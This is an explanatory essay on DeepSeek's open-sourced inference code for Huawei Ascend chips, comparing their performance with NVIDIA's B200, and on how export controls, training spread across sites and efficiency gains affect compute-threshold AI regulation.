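On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system was already handling substantial traffic. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

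HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) reproduces DeepSeek's published comparison of an Ascend chip with an unnamed rival. Under full load, the Ascend chip had 33% of the rival's throughput in prefill and 42% in decoding. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, it earned 118 yuan an hour and the rival earned 318. About 97% of the input came from the cache, so these speeds depend on traffic with long, repeated prompts.

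An analysis on a Chinese business site, 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, compares the Ascend 950DT with NVIDIA's B200 by reading values from DeepSeek's charts. The Ascend has 18% of the B200's peak FP8 speed and half of its memory bandwidth. In decoding, the gap depends on how many requests each chip handles at once:

| Simultaneous requests per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ratio |
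|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The analysis credits software with the difference between 18% on paper and about 37% in prefill. This is only partly right, as its author recognises, because the B200 wasn't using its full arithmetic speed in these tests. The chips' near-equal performance at eight requests has little commercial value, since each chip then produces only a fraction of the tokens it could. Under heavy load, an operator needs two to three Ascend chips to replace one B200. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* puts the ratio at three to five for the newer B300.

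The release should help other companies, but it doesn't include everything needed to run a service. An expert quoted in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) says DeepSeek has not fully published the parts that share caches between machines, separate prefill from decoding and balance the load. He also expects the release to free some high-end chips for developing new models, which may be its most important effect on export controls. If a company uses half of its NVIDIA chips to serve users and can move that work to Ascend, it can double the number it has for training, even if nobody trains on Ascend.

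Training on Ascend is still only a plan for DeepSeek. Liang told investors that using more domestic chips for training was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

Better software cannot close the gap between Huawei's chip supply and NVIDIA's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s, while NVIDIA will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would then be 3.8% of NVIDIA's. If Ascend chips ran at 12% MFU and NVIDIA's at 34%, Huawei's useful compute would be only 1.3% of NVIDIA's. Matching NVIDIA's software would nearly triple that figure, but only to 3.8%. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will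 remain about four years behind in both chip performance and total compute until 2030.

Export controls also encourage software work that makes them less effective. Chinese developers who can't get enough NVIDIA chips have a strong reason to find and fix faults in Huawei's CANN software, and Huawei can use what they learn to design later chips. So far, the controls seem to have reduced Chinese developers' compute by far more than software has recovered.

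### Training across several sites

Some rules depend on finding large clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s in BF16. The assumption was that a frontier training run needs all its chips in one place. Training methods that need only occasional data exchange weaken this assumption, because they let several smaller sites train one model together over ordinary connections.

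Spreading a training run across sites affects a FLOP threshold less, since the threshold applies to the whole run wherever the chips are. But regulators would find it harder to check a developer's figures if they had to combine records from many sites, perhaps in different countries. Rules based on hardware could count all the chips a developer owns or rents, not just those in one building. Barnett mentions enforcing hardware caps with a central register of chips and ways to verify their location.

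The problem is still small at the frontier. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold. Large companies that link their own data centres could use much more compute, but regulators already know about them. Barnett calls for research into how much compute it takes to develop these methods, because a hardware cap would do little to contain them if small experiments were enough.

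### Changing the thresholds

Regulators can respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold over time. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold to reflect algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, and California's law calls for annual recommendations on updating its definitions. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the EU would have to lower its threshold to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years to keep covering the same level of capability. The new threshold would cover DeepSeek-V3 and even Covenant-72B.

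Nobody can set such a schedule in advance, because the growth rate of efficiency is too uncertain. Anson Ho's range of 2- to 50-fold a year would put the threshold after three years between 8 × 10¹⁹ and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower figure is twice the compute used in the original Transformer paper, and a rule at that level would cover a huge number of harmless projects.

Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold also depends on the purpose of the rule. A regulator who wants to watch only the most advanced models should raise it as frontier training grows, or more and more ordinary models will cross it. A regulator who wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower it. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. Neither regulator needs to adjust a FLOP threshold when MFU rises, but a cap on chips would need adjusting every time utilisation improved.

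### Capability tests and rules for developers

Regulators can test what a model can do instead of inferring its capability from training compute. The AI Act already allows the Commission to classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of parameters and users. A model like DeepSeek-V3 could therefore come under the systemic-risk rules even though its training compute was below the threshold.

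Tests come after much of the training is complete, so regulators can't use them to decide which planned runs to watch. They may also understate what a model can do, since tools, better prompts and longer reasoning can improve its results later without another large training run. Cheaper inference adds to this problem. If a serving engine halves the cost of each attempt, a user with the testers' budget can make twice as many attempts at a difficult task as they did.

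Rules can also apply to developers instead of individual models. California and New York already do this in part, reserving their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Faster kernels don't change a company's revenue. A rule based on total research compute spending would also cover experiments and unreleased models, which matter because final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. But a rule for large companies misses a small one that trains a powerful model cheaply, which becomes easier as efficiency improves.

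### Compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, compute remains useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before training starts from the planned number of parameters and tokens. A regulator can check that figure against chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills, whereas a capability test's result may depend on who carries it out. Most AI projects also use far less than the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so they avoid the cost of testing.

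Some algorithms save the most compute in large training runs, which strengthens the case for compute thresholds. Better systems software hardly weakens it, because using chips more fully doesn't change the number of operations counted. The main risk is treating a model as safe just because it falls below the threshold. Testing the capabilities of selected smaller models, especially those trained on a larger model's output or with extensive reinforcement learning, would catch some of the cases that a FLOP count misses.
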